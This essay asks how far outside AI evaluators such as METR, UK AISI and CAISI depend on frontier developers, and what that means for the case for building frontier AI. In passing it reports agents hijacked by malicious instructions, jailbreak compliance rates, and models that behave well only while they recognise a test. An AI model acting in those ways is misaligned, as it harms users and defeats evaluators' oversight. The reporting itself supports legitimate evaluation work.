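# Three ways outside AI safety bodies may depend on the AI industry, and what each implies for the case for building frontier AI

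## The argument that careful developers must build, and the outside bodies cited against it

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. The few companies that train them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, are usually called frontier developers, whatever their motives. Over the last few years, people in and around the industry have come to expect certain practices of these developers, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or announcing in advance which abilities would require them to add safeguards. An expected practice like this is a safety norm. It may rest on custom, a public pledge, a technical standard or law.

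The origin of these norms matters to a long-running dispute within AI safety. Many of Anthropic's leaders and staff think advanced AI could be catastrophic. They justify building it partly by arguing that a careful company at the frontier can change how other companies behave. That argument is much weaker if organisations that have never trained a frontier model can do the same.

### The outside bodies

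METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, to judge whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research is an evaluator best known for testing whether models deceive the people who oversee them. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that has been building a large testing team since November 2023. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe those systems are. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, does comparable testing. Other groups rate the companies, such as AI Lab Watch, which scored developers on their safety practices.

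### The argument for building

The "someone must build" argument starts from the prediction that others will build frontier AI anyway. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave a full version of the argument in July 2025, six months into a job advising Anthropic on the risks of advanced AI. He said in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that the incentive to build is huge and that "someone is going to build it".

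Karnofsky thinks many of his critics are wrong to see the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would prefer a slower pace but each speeds up for fear of the rest. On their view, a careful company that joins the race is part of the problem. He thinks too many of the players do not want to slow down at all. If Anthropic withdrew, he expects they would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit. Even if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, he expects AI would slow only slightly, since others would pick up the investment and much of the talent. He would like AI to move more slowly, but still thinks such a withdrawal would do harm on balance.

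Karnofsky told his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that he is married to Anthropic's president, so he is hardly neutral. But his prediction is about other companies' motives, and readers can check it against how those companies behave. Wiblin objected that around 2019 to 2021 the few companies at the frontier had leaders who worried a good deal about AI, so restraint by one might have spread to the others. Karnofsky agreed that this was "directionally true", but doubted that the slowdown would have been large or that anyone would have made much use of the time.

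In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers. He also considers building too fast reckless, and says Anthropic has therefore looked for a middle way. The worry about authoritarian powers supports a slightly different conclusion from the worry that careless companies will build AI. The remedy for careless companies is a careful one, but any capable developer in a democracy, careful or not, would seem to address the worry about authoritarian states.

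Neither prediction explains what good a careful developer does once it reaches the frontier. Proponents give two answers, one about research and one about norms, which are easy to confuse.

The research answer is the older one. In *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), Anthropic says that a major reason it exists is that safety researchers need to work on frontier systems, which requires an institution that can both handle large models and put safety first. Some of the dangers that worry Anthropic most may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. The company's examples are debate, in which models argue against each other so that a person can judge between them, and Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles. Researchers also have to see how a method holds up as models grow. And if large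 models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only work with large models will produce convincing evidence of it.

These are all reasons for somebody to study frontier models, but they do not yet show that the people who study them must also build them. Anthropic argues for that step in a footnote. It says that access through an API, which lets customers send a model prompts and receive its answers, is not enough, because research on a model's inner workings, or on how further training changes it, requires the company to develop its own systems. Anthropic also acknowledges that research with a safety motive might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and calls the choice a difficult trade-off.

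OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a related claim in 2023 when he called safety and capabilities a "false dichotomy" and said his company's best safety work had come from its most capable models. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* (2026) quotes both companies and tests the idea. Its author gathered 521 safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025 and had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, score each on a four-point scale for how far its central result depended on frontier models. Of the 477 it could score, only 13 (2.7%) needed frontier capability or access. In another 32.9%, stronger models materially helped, but the central finding also held on weaker ones. The remaining 64.4% relied on weaker models or on none. The frontier-dependent share was higher among the most cited quarter of the papers (7.3%) and in research on controlling and monitoring models that may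 be untrustworthy (8.9%).

That is strong evidence against the claim that safety research in general needs the frontier, but weaker evidence against what Anthropic wrote, because the dangers the company had in mind may not appear until systems are more capable than those of 2025. The evidence is also subject to selection bias, since a collection of published work leaves out studies that outsiders never attempted because they lacked access.

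The clearest recent statement of the norm answer is Amodei's (2026) November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a careful developer's good practices push its competitors to match them, either because they want to hire the same people or because they can copy techniques the careful developer has published. If Anthropic worked this way, he writes, it could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. This compares two worlds that both contain frontier AI and differ only in whether Anthropic exists. Someone who doubts Karnofsky's prediction, and thinks the absence of careful builders would slow the whole field considerably, will want a different comparison.

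Amodei admits that a company in the lead can pull harder on the others in a race to the top, but also accelerates the field. He still thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees, and Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so draws its competitors into both races. He considers Anthropic's "top" to be "woefully inadequate", so he does not think the race to the top justifies the race to superintelligence. He also notes that Amodei concedes a company can exert this kind of pull from second place.

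Karnofsky gives some of both answers. He told 80,000 Hours that there are many ways to reduce AI risk that "you can only do" as a competitive frontier company, and described three: working out cheap safety measures that others might adopt, competing on responsibility, and informing the world about what powerful models do. A few sentences later he made the weaker claim that such a company is in a "much better position" to do these things. The difference between the two claims matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to build. Karnofsky does not think good safety work happens only at Anthropic, and he said other organisations were doing "amazing work".

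Either answer can fail without the other. A careful developer might do research that nobody else could do but influence no one, or it might influence everyone even though others could have done its research. Critics use their best-known counterexample against the norm answer.

### The counterexample and the reply

In a frontier safety policy, a developer names the dangerous abilities it is not yet ready to handle and ties stronger safeguards to them. Anthropic calls its policy a responsible scaling policy. The idea came from outside the companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* says that METR introduced the concept in 2023 and that the first policy followed that September; the 2025 edition counts twelve policies. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, a published talk, similarly says that in early 2023 METR, with advice from Paul Christiano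 and others, first formulated what companies ought to promise.

METR, a nonprofit with no frontier model of its own, drafted one of the industry's central safety norms, so a critic can reasonably ask what building frontier models contributed to it. The example is awkward, though, because Anthropic claims it too. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, a critical essay, observes that the company often cites its safety framework as evidence that such a race can work. Meta published its own framework 17 months after Anthropic's, which the essay argues is rather slow for a race. Critics emphasize METR's proposal, while Anthropic emphasizes its own adoption of it.

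A defender of building will first point out that METR could propose a policy, but only a developer could put one into practice. Much of the evaluators' work also depends on developers. METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from the employees of frontier developers. Yet it has run its pilot risk assessments in partnership with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have supplied access to models and free use of them. Evaluators are also coming to need more from developers. A model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts, so Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that outside evaluators need "white-box" access, meaning a view of the model's internal workings as well as its answers.

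Companies are mostly under no obligation to give outside evaluators access to their models. In the discussion under *Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 post, one commenter argued that METR had good reason to keep quiet about any special access it had, because other groups would start pestering the companies for the same and outsiders were "relying solely on their goodwill". Another commenter objected that safety groups should not make the companies' arguments for them. The disagreement suggests how dependence could affect an evaluator's conduct even when no company has asked for anything.

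Some of Anthropic's critics make the same observation. In September, Amodei committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside assessors such as METR with access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the comparison fails because bank supervisors have the threat of serious government penalties behind them. He agrees in effect that an evaluator without such backing is weak, but he concludes that the industry cannot restrain itself, which is nearly the opposite of what a defender of building would like to conclude from the same weakness.

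One can therefore accept that the outside bodies depend on developers and still dispute what follows, partly because the reply can be read in three ways. Only one reading implies that anybody needs safety-motivated labs, meaning frontier developers that make real sacrifices to reduce risk when neither law nor the market requires it.

An example from Karnofsky's interview helps separate these kinds of dependence. Animal welfare advocates, with money from Open Philanthropy, asked grocers and fast-food companies to pledge to sell only cage-free eggs. Many soon made the pledge, though he estimates that the companies have kept perhaps half of their pledges, or somewhat more. He warns that AI companies are bigger and more resistant to protest. Still, the example is useful because the advocates sold no eggs themselves, yet their campaign depended on the egg business in ways that are easy to tell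 apart.

The reply may mean that frontier models must exist, much as the advocates would have had no standard to propose if nobody had kept hens for eggs. It may mean that some developer must cooperate, as the campaign would have failed if every grocer and restaurant chain had refused to sign. Or it may mean that safety-motivated labs in particular must be at the frontier. The equivalent in the hen campaign would be a grocer willing to lose money for the hens' sake, but by Karnofsky's account the campaign didn't need one, because ten protesters and the prospect of bad publicity were enough.

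## What it means for an outside body to depend on something

An outside body depends on a factor if, with everything else held fixed, its work would fail or be much weaker without that factor. The same test applies to all three readings, with a different factor removed in each. In existence dependence, the factor is frontier models themselves. In cooperation dependence, it is any access, information or agreement from developers. In safety-lab dependence, it is the presence of safety-motivated labs at the frontier, so the test removes those labs and leaves the other developers in place.

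This removal test borrows from a family of theories about causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, their basic idea is that "c caused e" can be explained by the conditional "If c had not occurred, e would not have occurred". David Lewis published the best-known version in 1973. According to the same entry, he later revised it fairly radically after doubts about how it treated preemption, where a backup cause would have produced the effect anyway. For example, suppose Anthropic gives an evaluator access to a model for a study, and OpenAI would have done the same if Anthropic had refused. The access Anthropic gave helped cause the study, but the study would have gone ahead without Anthropic.

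That is awkward for a theory of causation, but it suits the question here. Someone deciding whether to build a frontier lab wants to know what the lab would add, and it would add little if someone else was ready to do the same work. So even a complete list of what safety-motivated labs have done for evaluators can't establish dependence without evidence about who else would have done it.

Even if we "hold everything else fixed", removing a factor also removes whatever it caused. If rivals let evaluators in only because a careful lab did so first, then removing the lab removes the rivals' cooperation too. But the lab's staff and investors would still be around. If other companies hired many of the staff, as Karnofsky expects, some of them might make their new employers more willing to give evaluators access. Other former staff might join the outside bodies. The answer can depend on which of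 these effects one assumes. There is also no sharp line at which work becomes "much weaker". An evaluator that gets a week with a model instead of a month has lost something, but few people would say its work had failed.

### Stages of the work

An outside body's work can be split into four stages: gathering evidence, proposing a norm, getting developers to adopt it, and checking whether they comply. A body may depend heavily on developers at one stage and hardly at all at another.

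An outside body needs people who understand the subject to draft a proposed norm, but it doesn't need any company's permission. Voluntary adoption requires the company's agreement. What the body needs in order to check compliance depends on the norm. If developers have promised to publish a safety policy, anyone can look for it on their websites, but if they have promised to test a model before releasing it, an outsider needs some information about what happened inside the company.

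An outside body depends on AI developers for some of its evidence, but not all of it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) divides what a thorough evaluation needs into upstream information, about how a developer built the model, and downstream information, about what happens when people deploy and use it. The developer holds the upstream information. Much of the downstream information would come from the organisations that use the model, but often nobody collects it. A group studying how AI affects hospital patients may therefore need the hospital's help more than the developer's, although only the developer can supply some facts, such as where the training data came from.

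Something may also depend on another thing to start but not to continue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Dependence* gives the example of children, who could not have come into existence without their parents but can outlive them. The entry is about metaphysical dependence, which it contrasts with causal dependence, but the point applies here too. A norm may need a willing first adopter but survive after that company abandons it, because other companies have hired staff to carry out the practice or customers have come to expect it. But a costly practice that nobody outside can check might lapse as soon as its main supporter loses interest.

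So the removal test has two versions, one in which the factor was never there and one in which it disappears now. Evidence that a safety-motivated lab started a norm in 2023 doesn't show that the norm still depends on the lab in 2026, and a lab that had no part in starting a norm might be its main support today. The first version bears on whether founding the lab was a good idea, and the second on whether the lab should stay at the frontier.

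### Three imagined worlds

Imagine a small nonprofit that wants every developer to test its models, before release, for the ability to break into computer networks.

In the first world there are no frontier models, in the sense that AI development stopped years ago at models too weak to break into anything. The nonprofit can still write a proposal based on forecasts and what people know about human hackers, and a few companies might even sign a promise about models they have no plans to build. But the nonprofit has nothing to test or check. Its work fails, but the failure does little harm because the danger it was meant to reduce is also absent.

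In the second world companies build and sell models much as they do now, but none of them will deal with the nonprofit. They give it no early access and don't answer its questions. It can still buy access like any other customer, until a company closes its account. It can also download open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run them. It can therefore show that a model is able to hack, but only after the model is released. It can still write its proposal, but no company will adopt it voluntarily, so only a law could put it into effect. The nonprofit also cannot tell whether a company ran its tests before release unless someone inside the company talks.

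In the third of these worlds, several developers cooperate, but none of them is motivated by safety. They cooperate for commercial reasons, such as a bank wanting to see outside test results before it buys, an insurer asking for them, or the company wanting to say that someone independent has looked. All four stages can still go ahead, but they might not go as well, because a company with only commercial reasons to cooperate might offer a narrower test or stop cooperating after an embarrassing result.

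Even if the nonprofit could do its job in the third world, it might still depend on safety-motivated labs, because removing those labs from the actual world might not lead to the third world. If the other companies cooperate mainly because a careful lab makes refusing look bad, removing that lab would lead to something closer to the second world. Which world would result depends on the other companies, so studying the nonprofit alone can't settle the question.

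### What follows from what

Cooperation dependence implies existence dependence, at least for work about frontier models, because without frontier models there would be no frontier developers to cooperate. Safety-lab dependence also implies existence dependence, because a lab can't be at the frontier unless frontier models exist.

Neither cooperation dependence nor safety-lab dependence implies the other. A body that needs some developer's help may get it from a company with purely commercial motives. The reverse case is less obvious. Picture a ratings group that grades companies only on what they publish, and whose letters no company has ever answered. One safety-motivated lab publishes far more about its testing than the law or its customers require, and its rivals publish too, so as not to look bad. Take the lab away and the publications dry up, leaving the group with nothing to grade.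 The group needs the lab, though no developer has ever helped it. (One could insist that publishing something for the whole world counts as cooperating with the ratings group, but then almost anything a company does in public would count.)

Existence dependence and cooperation dependence do not imply safety-lab dependence. A defender of building might show that METR would have no work without frontier models, or that it would be severely limited if every company shut it out, but neither would establish that METR needs Anthropic. Likewise, if a critic shows that METR could manage without Anthropic, it doesn't follow that METR could manage with no developers at all.

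The mistake is easy to make because "it needs some developer" sounds so much like "there is some developer it needs". Philosophers call the first generic dependence and the second rigid dependence. A set depends rigidly on its members, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because it cannot exist without those very members. A living organism depends only generically on its cells, because it must have some but can survive the replacement of any of them. An evaluator that wants to learn how frontier models behave usually depends generically on developers.

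### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose an evaluator needs at least one developer to give it access. Four ordinary developers each agree with probability 0.3, and they decide independently. The chance that all four refuse is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.24, so the chance that at least one agrees is 0.76. If there is also a safety-motivated lab that agrees with probability 0.9, the chance that all five refuse falls to 0.24 × 0.1, or about 0.02, and the evaluator gets access with probability 0.98. The lab's 22 additional percentage points are useful, but the evaluator hardly depends on the lab, because it would have a 76% chance of access without it.

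Suppose instead that each ordinary developer has a 0.3 chance of agreeing only because of the lab's example, and would otherwise have a 0.1 chance. Without the lab, the chance that at least one of the four agrees is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. With the lab, the evaluator's chance is still 98%, so removing the lab lowers it by 64 percentage points. Of those, 22 come from losing the lab's own willingness to cooperate and 42 from losing its effect on its rivals. On these numbers, the case for safety-lab dependence rests mostly on the race to the top.

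All this assumes that one developer is enough. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes two kinds of public good. With a best-shot good, everyone benefits from the largest single contribution, while with a weakest-link good, everyone is limited to the smallest. Evidence about how frontier models behave is often close to best-shot, since one careful study of one model can inform the whole field. A norm against releasing models that can help build weapons is closer to weakest-link, because a single company that ignores it can undo much of its benefit. Many norms lie in between. The table gives the chance of success when a norm needs one developer, three developers or all of them.

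| The norm needs | With the lab | No lab, others stay at 0.3 | Ordinary developer in the lab's place | No lab, others fall to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 98% | 76% | 83% | 34% |
| Three developers | 32% | 8% | 16% | 0.4% |
| Every developer | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.01% |

In the bottom row, where every developer must agree, removing the lab slightly improves the chance of agreement if the others stay at 0.3, because one fewer company has to agree. If the others would fall to 0.1 without it, the lab makes unanimity about 70 times more likely, but still very unlikely. When a norm needs every developer, the outcome depends on the reluctant ones, and an enthusiastic developer can do little except change their minds. The lab's own vote matters most in the middle row, where it raises the chance of success fourfold even if the lab influences nobody.

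The fourth column shows the lab's effect if some ordinary company would otherwise have taken its place. In the top row, the lab then adds 15 points instead of 22. Someone who believes that others will build frontier AI anyway should probably look at this column before the one to its left.

The assumption that developers decide independently is doubtful, since they watch one another and share many customers. At the extreme, the four ordinary developers might always make the same decision, all agreeing with probability 0.3 and otherwise all refusing. The evaluator's chance of finding one willing developer without the lab then falls from 76% to 30%, and the lab raises it to 93%. A lab that decides independently is therefore much more valuable when the others decide together. For a norm that needs every developer's agreement, deciding together raises the chance from under 1% to 30% without the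 lab (27% with it), so anything that could sway all four at once would be far more valuable than one more willing company.

The lab's example could also make other developers less cooperative. Hirshleifer showed that people underprovide a public good even more under the best-shot rule, where each can leave the job to somebody else. If ordinary developers reasoned that the evaluator already had a willing host, the lab's presence might lower their probability of cooperating from 0.3 to 0.1. The evaluator would still get in with probability 0.93, so the lab would still improve its chance of access, but only by 17 percentage points.

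### Substitutes and power

The table measures dependence by how likely the work is to go ahead. It leaves out how much influence a developer gains over a body that needs it, which depends heavily on what alternatives the body has. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Emerson (1962) proposed that A's dependence on B rises with how much A cares about the goals that B can help or hinder, and falls as A finds other ways of reaching them, allowing for the drawbacks of those alternatives. B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. On this view, power is a property of a relationship, and events outside the relationship can change it. Emerson gives the example of two children who have only each other to play with. A third child moves in nearby and befriends one of them, who slowly comes to dominate the other, perhaps without either noticing why.

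If only one developer is willing to work with an evaluator, the evaluator depends on that developer. A second willing developer reduces the first one's power over the evaluator, even if the evaluator never works with the second. So an evaluator can depend heavily on developers' cooperation without any one company having much power over it.

This works only where one developer can substitute for another. Access to a Google model is a fair substitute for access to an OpenAI model if the question is how frontier models behave in general, but not if the question is whether OpenAI kept a promise. Each developer largely controls access to the facts about its own conduct, so an evaluator with five willing hosts for its research may still need the goodwill of each to check on them. Unlike in most of the earlier examples, checking on a developer therefore depends on that particular company, whether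 it is careful or careless.

Emerson also listed four ways in which an unequal relationship can become more balanced, and outside bodies could try all of them. The weaker party can care less about what the stronger one offers, as an evaluator does if it gives up testing unreleased models. It can find alternatives, such as open-weight models. It can give the stronger party more reason to value the relationship, usually by conferring status, as a respected evaluator's approval may do. Weaker parties can also band together. If evaluators agreed not to work below certain minimum terms, a company wanting an outside assessment would have to meet those terms, at least until someone set up a less demanding evaluator.

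### Dependence and lack of independence

A body can depend on an industry and still report on it honestly. Restaurant inspectors would have no work without restaurants, but restaurants don't decide what the inspectors report. An evaluator lacks independence when the companies it assesses, or others who supply what it needs, can bias or control its findings. Needing something in order to work is a different problem, but it often leads to a lack of independence. For example, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that assessors who hope to see a developer's next model may feel pressure to avoid findings that would put their access at risk.

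Contracts can ease that pressure. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends, as a minimum, that evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and take no payment that depends on the result. These protections would leave an evaluator freer to report what it found, but it still could not continue its assessments if the developer declined to renew the arrangement.

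Bias can also arise with little or no dependence. Kalkar and colleagues cite earlier work describing "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the staff of frontier companies, who often share professional circles and ideas about which risks matter. For example, a retired engineer who tests open-weight models with her own money needs nobody's permission, but she may still be lenient toward her former colleagues.

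In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) separate many of these things in a framework with three requirements for independent evaluation: freedom to choose methods, interpret results and publish without undue influence; the practical ability to run and repeat tests; and an institution that lasts long enough to keep testing. An evaluator can meet one requirement without meeting the others. For example, it might be free to publish whatever it likes but rely on computing credits that will soon run out.

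Adan and colleagues also distinguish authority over an evaluation's design from authority over its infrastructure, meaning the computing power, data, funding and model access it runs on. They applied this distinction to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Where African teams controlled the design but not the infrastructure, their independence was at most partial. Only two projects reached a high level of independence, and both controlled design and infrastructure. This is limited evidence, because twelve cases are few and, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge, their framework defines independence partly by the ability to run tests. Their coding rule is still instructive. They counted a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource for as long as it lasted, but counted credits from a provider as only partial control, because the provider could take them back.

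The framework's most useful distinction for the argument about building is between contingent gaps, which more resources would close, and structural gaps, which would remain until someone changed the terms on which evaluators get those resources. Money doesn't seem to explain every gap in Africa. One of the twelve projects, a study of fetal ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries, ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, yet the African sites had no part in designing or analysing it. Adan and colleagues also looked at three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes. Kenya's institute wrote new test tasks on fraud and phishing for the 2025 exercise on AI agents, but no record shows it running a model in any of the exercises. No record shows Canada's institute doing so either, although Canada is a rich country. The documents don't show whether either institute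 wanted a larger role.

A safety-motivated lab can do a lot to reduce contingent gaps by giving evaluators free use of its models, more time with them, a closer look at how they work, and better contract terms. But if the lab can withdraw all of this when it chooses, the structural gap remains, and the evaluator depends on the lab's motives not changing.

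## Dependence on frontier models existing

An outside body that never asks developers for special access has none to lose. It can pay to use the models that companies sell and download open-weight ones. If that is enough for its work, it needs the industry only to build good models and to sell or publish them.

### Research without permission

Any well-funded group could copy the design of METR's best-known measurement. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. METR's researchers timed people on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to models, and estimated how quickly success fell as the tasks got longer. No step requires a developer's permission. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving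 rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour.

METR is an imperfect example of this dependence, because developers have given it free use of their models. Safeguards are another complication, because a company that makes its public model refuse requests about AI research also makes it harder for anyone to measure the model's ability in that area, unless the company lifts the restriction for them.

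The US government's tests of Chinese models are a cleaner case. In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It ran the model on cloud computers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and its account mentions no help from the company. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, including hacking, software engineering and mathematics, and committed to them in advance so that it could not pick tests by their results. It kept one benchmark private and drew another from a set of puzzles that few outsiders have seen. To check that it was running the model properly, it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores.

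To combine the results, CAISI treated the models like students sitting an exam. It estimated the chance that model *i* solves task *j* as σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. On the published scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. That gap means GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time.

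DeepSeek's own figures indicated that its model matched American models about two months old, while CAISI's indicated that it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek V4 scored close to GPT-5.5 on a well-known set of science questions (90% against 96%) but far below it on CAISI's private software test (44% against 78%). CAISI could dispute a developer's claims about its model without asking the developer for anything.

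In an earlier round of tests, in September 2025, CAISI looked for failures as well as abilities, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In a simulated environment, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. Some of the hijacked agents sent phishing emails or gave away users' passwords. When the testers used a common technique for getting round a model's safety training, known as jailbreaking, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Anyone who can send a model text and read its replies can run tests like these.

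CAISI needed nothing from DeepSeek, but it had a stake in the results of its evaluation. A presidential plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates".

UK AISI has done similar work, some of it cheaply. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes mid-2026 tests of two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2. The testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks and had it attack simulated company networks. They did not use the developers' own servers. When DeepSeek V4 occasionally refused a task, they tried again. A full-length run on a simulated network cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 and $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed Claude models. A small nonprofit could not do all of this on its own, because building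 the networks takes experts, but it could afford to run the models.

Comparisons with closed models are harder without help. In July 2026 the two institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a few days before its weights were due to become public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. But the institutes tested the American models without the safeguards that the public versions have. Ordinary customers can't turn those safeguards off, so this half of the comparison presumably needed the developers' help. An outsider without such help could have measured Kimi K3 well once its weights were public, but would probably have underestimated the American models, and therefore the gap.

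Outside research on open-weight models can also matter to people with no connection to AI companies. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 study of security fixes for the Firefox browser. Firefox's source code is public, so attackers can sometimes see a fix before users receive it. GLM 5.3, a newer model in the same series as GLM-5.2, turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases of the browser. Browser makers could respond by shipping fixes faster, whatever AI developers do.

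### Whether norms need frontier models

Outsiders need models to gather evidence about what models do, but it is less obvious that they need models to set norms. The claim that norms require frontier models can also be true but tell us very little, because "frontier" is relative and some models will be the most capable whenever any exist. A more useful version of the claim is that outsiders can't set a sensible norm about a danger until there are models capable of causing it.

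The history of frontier safety policies counts against that version. METR introduced the idea in 2023. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were incapable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He says that slowing down then to work on their alignment risks would have been like trying to learn about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. METR could still work out what companies ought to promise, because the promises were conditional and METR only had to foresee the dangerous abilities, not observe them. Similarly, states agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit before anyone had stationed one there.

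A defender of building could reply that rockets and nuclear weapons both existed in 1967, and that METR had large language models to learn from in 2023. Without those models, METR might have had little idea which abilities to worry about, and companies might have ignored the proposal. This seems right, but it supports only the fairly modest conclusion that METR needed models good enough to suggest where the technology was heading. Such models could be much less capable than dangerous ones.

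Capable models matter more when someone has to decide exactly what a norm requires. Suppose a company had promised extra safeguards for any model that could complete the 32-step attack the institutes used to test Kimi K3. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts. According to UK AISI and CAISI, this shows that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it access. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a path through it. To find out whether the promise sets the right threshold, someone would have to test capable models against better-defended networks.

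Other norms are about companies more than models. An outside body doesn't need to test any models to propose that developers publish their safety policies, report serious incidents or protect employees who raise concerns. These norms need an industry to apply to, but their content barely depends on how capable the latest model is.

### Open-weight models and Anthropic's case for the frontier

Anthropic's 2023 case concerned research, where the need for capable models is greater. Anthropic gave four reasons for studying large models, including the chance that the worst dangers appear only near human level. These reasons reflected a general view that safety research makes little progress without close contact with the systems it studies. Anthropic also worried that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on systems far behind the frontier.

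Even Anthropic planned to do some research on the most alarming problems well away from the frontier. In the same essay, it said it would study tendencies such as deception by deliberately training them into small models, but would not do this with models capable of serious harm.

Amodei's bacteria comparison is also somewhat hard to reconcile with the essay. If researchers could learn so little from the models of 2023 about aligning dangerous systems, access to those models was less valuable than Anthropic suggested at the time. Anthropic could answer that a company had to be building models in 2023 to have the best ones in 2026, when, in Amodei's words, they are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". But if the benefit comes now, Anthropic's access should be compared with the access outsiders can get now.

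Anthropic argued in its footnote that API access was not enough and that it had to develop its own systems, but it did not consider working on a large model that someone else had trained and published. Few models of that quality were available to download in March 2023, but that soon changed. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, came only 71 days after the first closed model to reach its score.

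With the weights and enough hardware, an outside researcher can study a model's inner workings and train it further, including by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for success. UK AISI says its team studying model transparency relies on open weights for some of its research. Anyone who keeps a copy of the weights can also repeat an experiment years later, whereas a company can change or retire a model it offers only through an interface, which may make old results impossible to check.

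Even with open weights, outside researchers face limits. Retraining a very large model costs far more than questioning it, so many researchers who are allowed to do it won't have the money. Training data is another gap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the training data information required by the standard definition of open source. Mozilla favours open source, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. In 2023 Anthropic wanted to trace models' outputs back to their training data, to learn whether a worrying reply was a near-copy of text in that data or a sign of lasting values. Outsiders can't do that with weights alone. What they learn about Kimi or DeepSeek may also not hold for Claude.

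Researchers who rely on open weights also have to wait for capabilities that closed models already have. According to Raschka, on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a public closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The lag for the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days. Epoch AI estimates an average lag of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla estimates about 4.4 months from METR's time horizons.

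Open models' lag looks longer on tests that developers can't see. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones. CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 fits that pattern. For hacking, UK AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. Barry estimates 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. An outside body should probably plan on a delay of three to ten months, depending on what it wants to study.

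A given lag matters more when progress is faster. Mozilla estimated that the closed models' time horizon doubled every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open ones. At the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues report, the same lag means closed models can handle tasks about 2.3 times as long.

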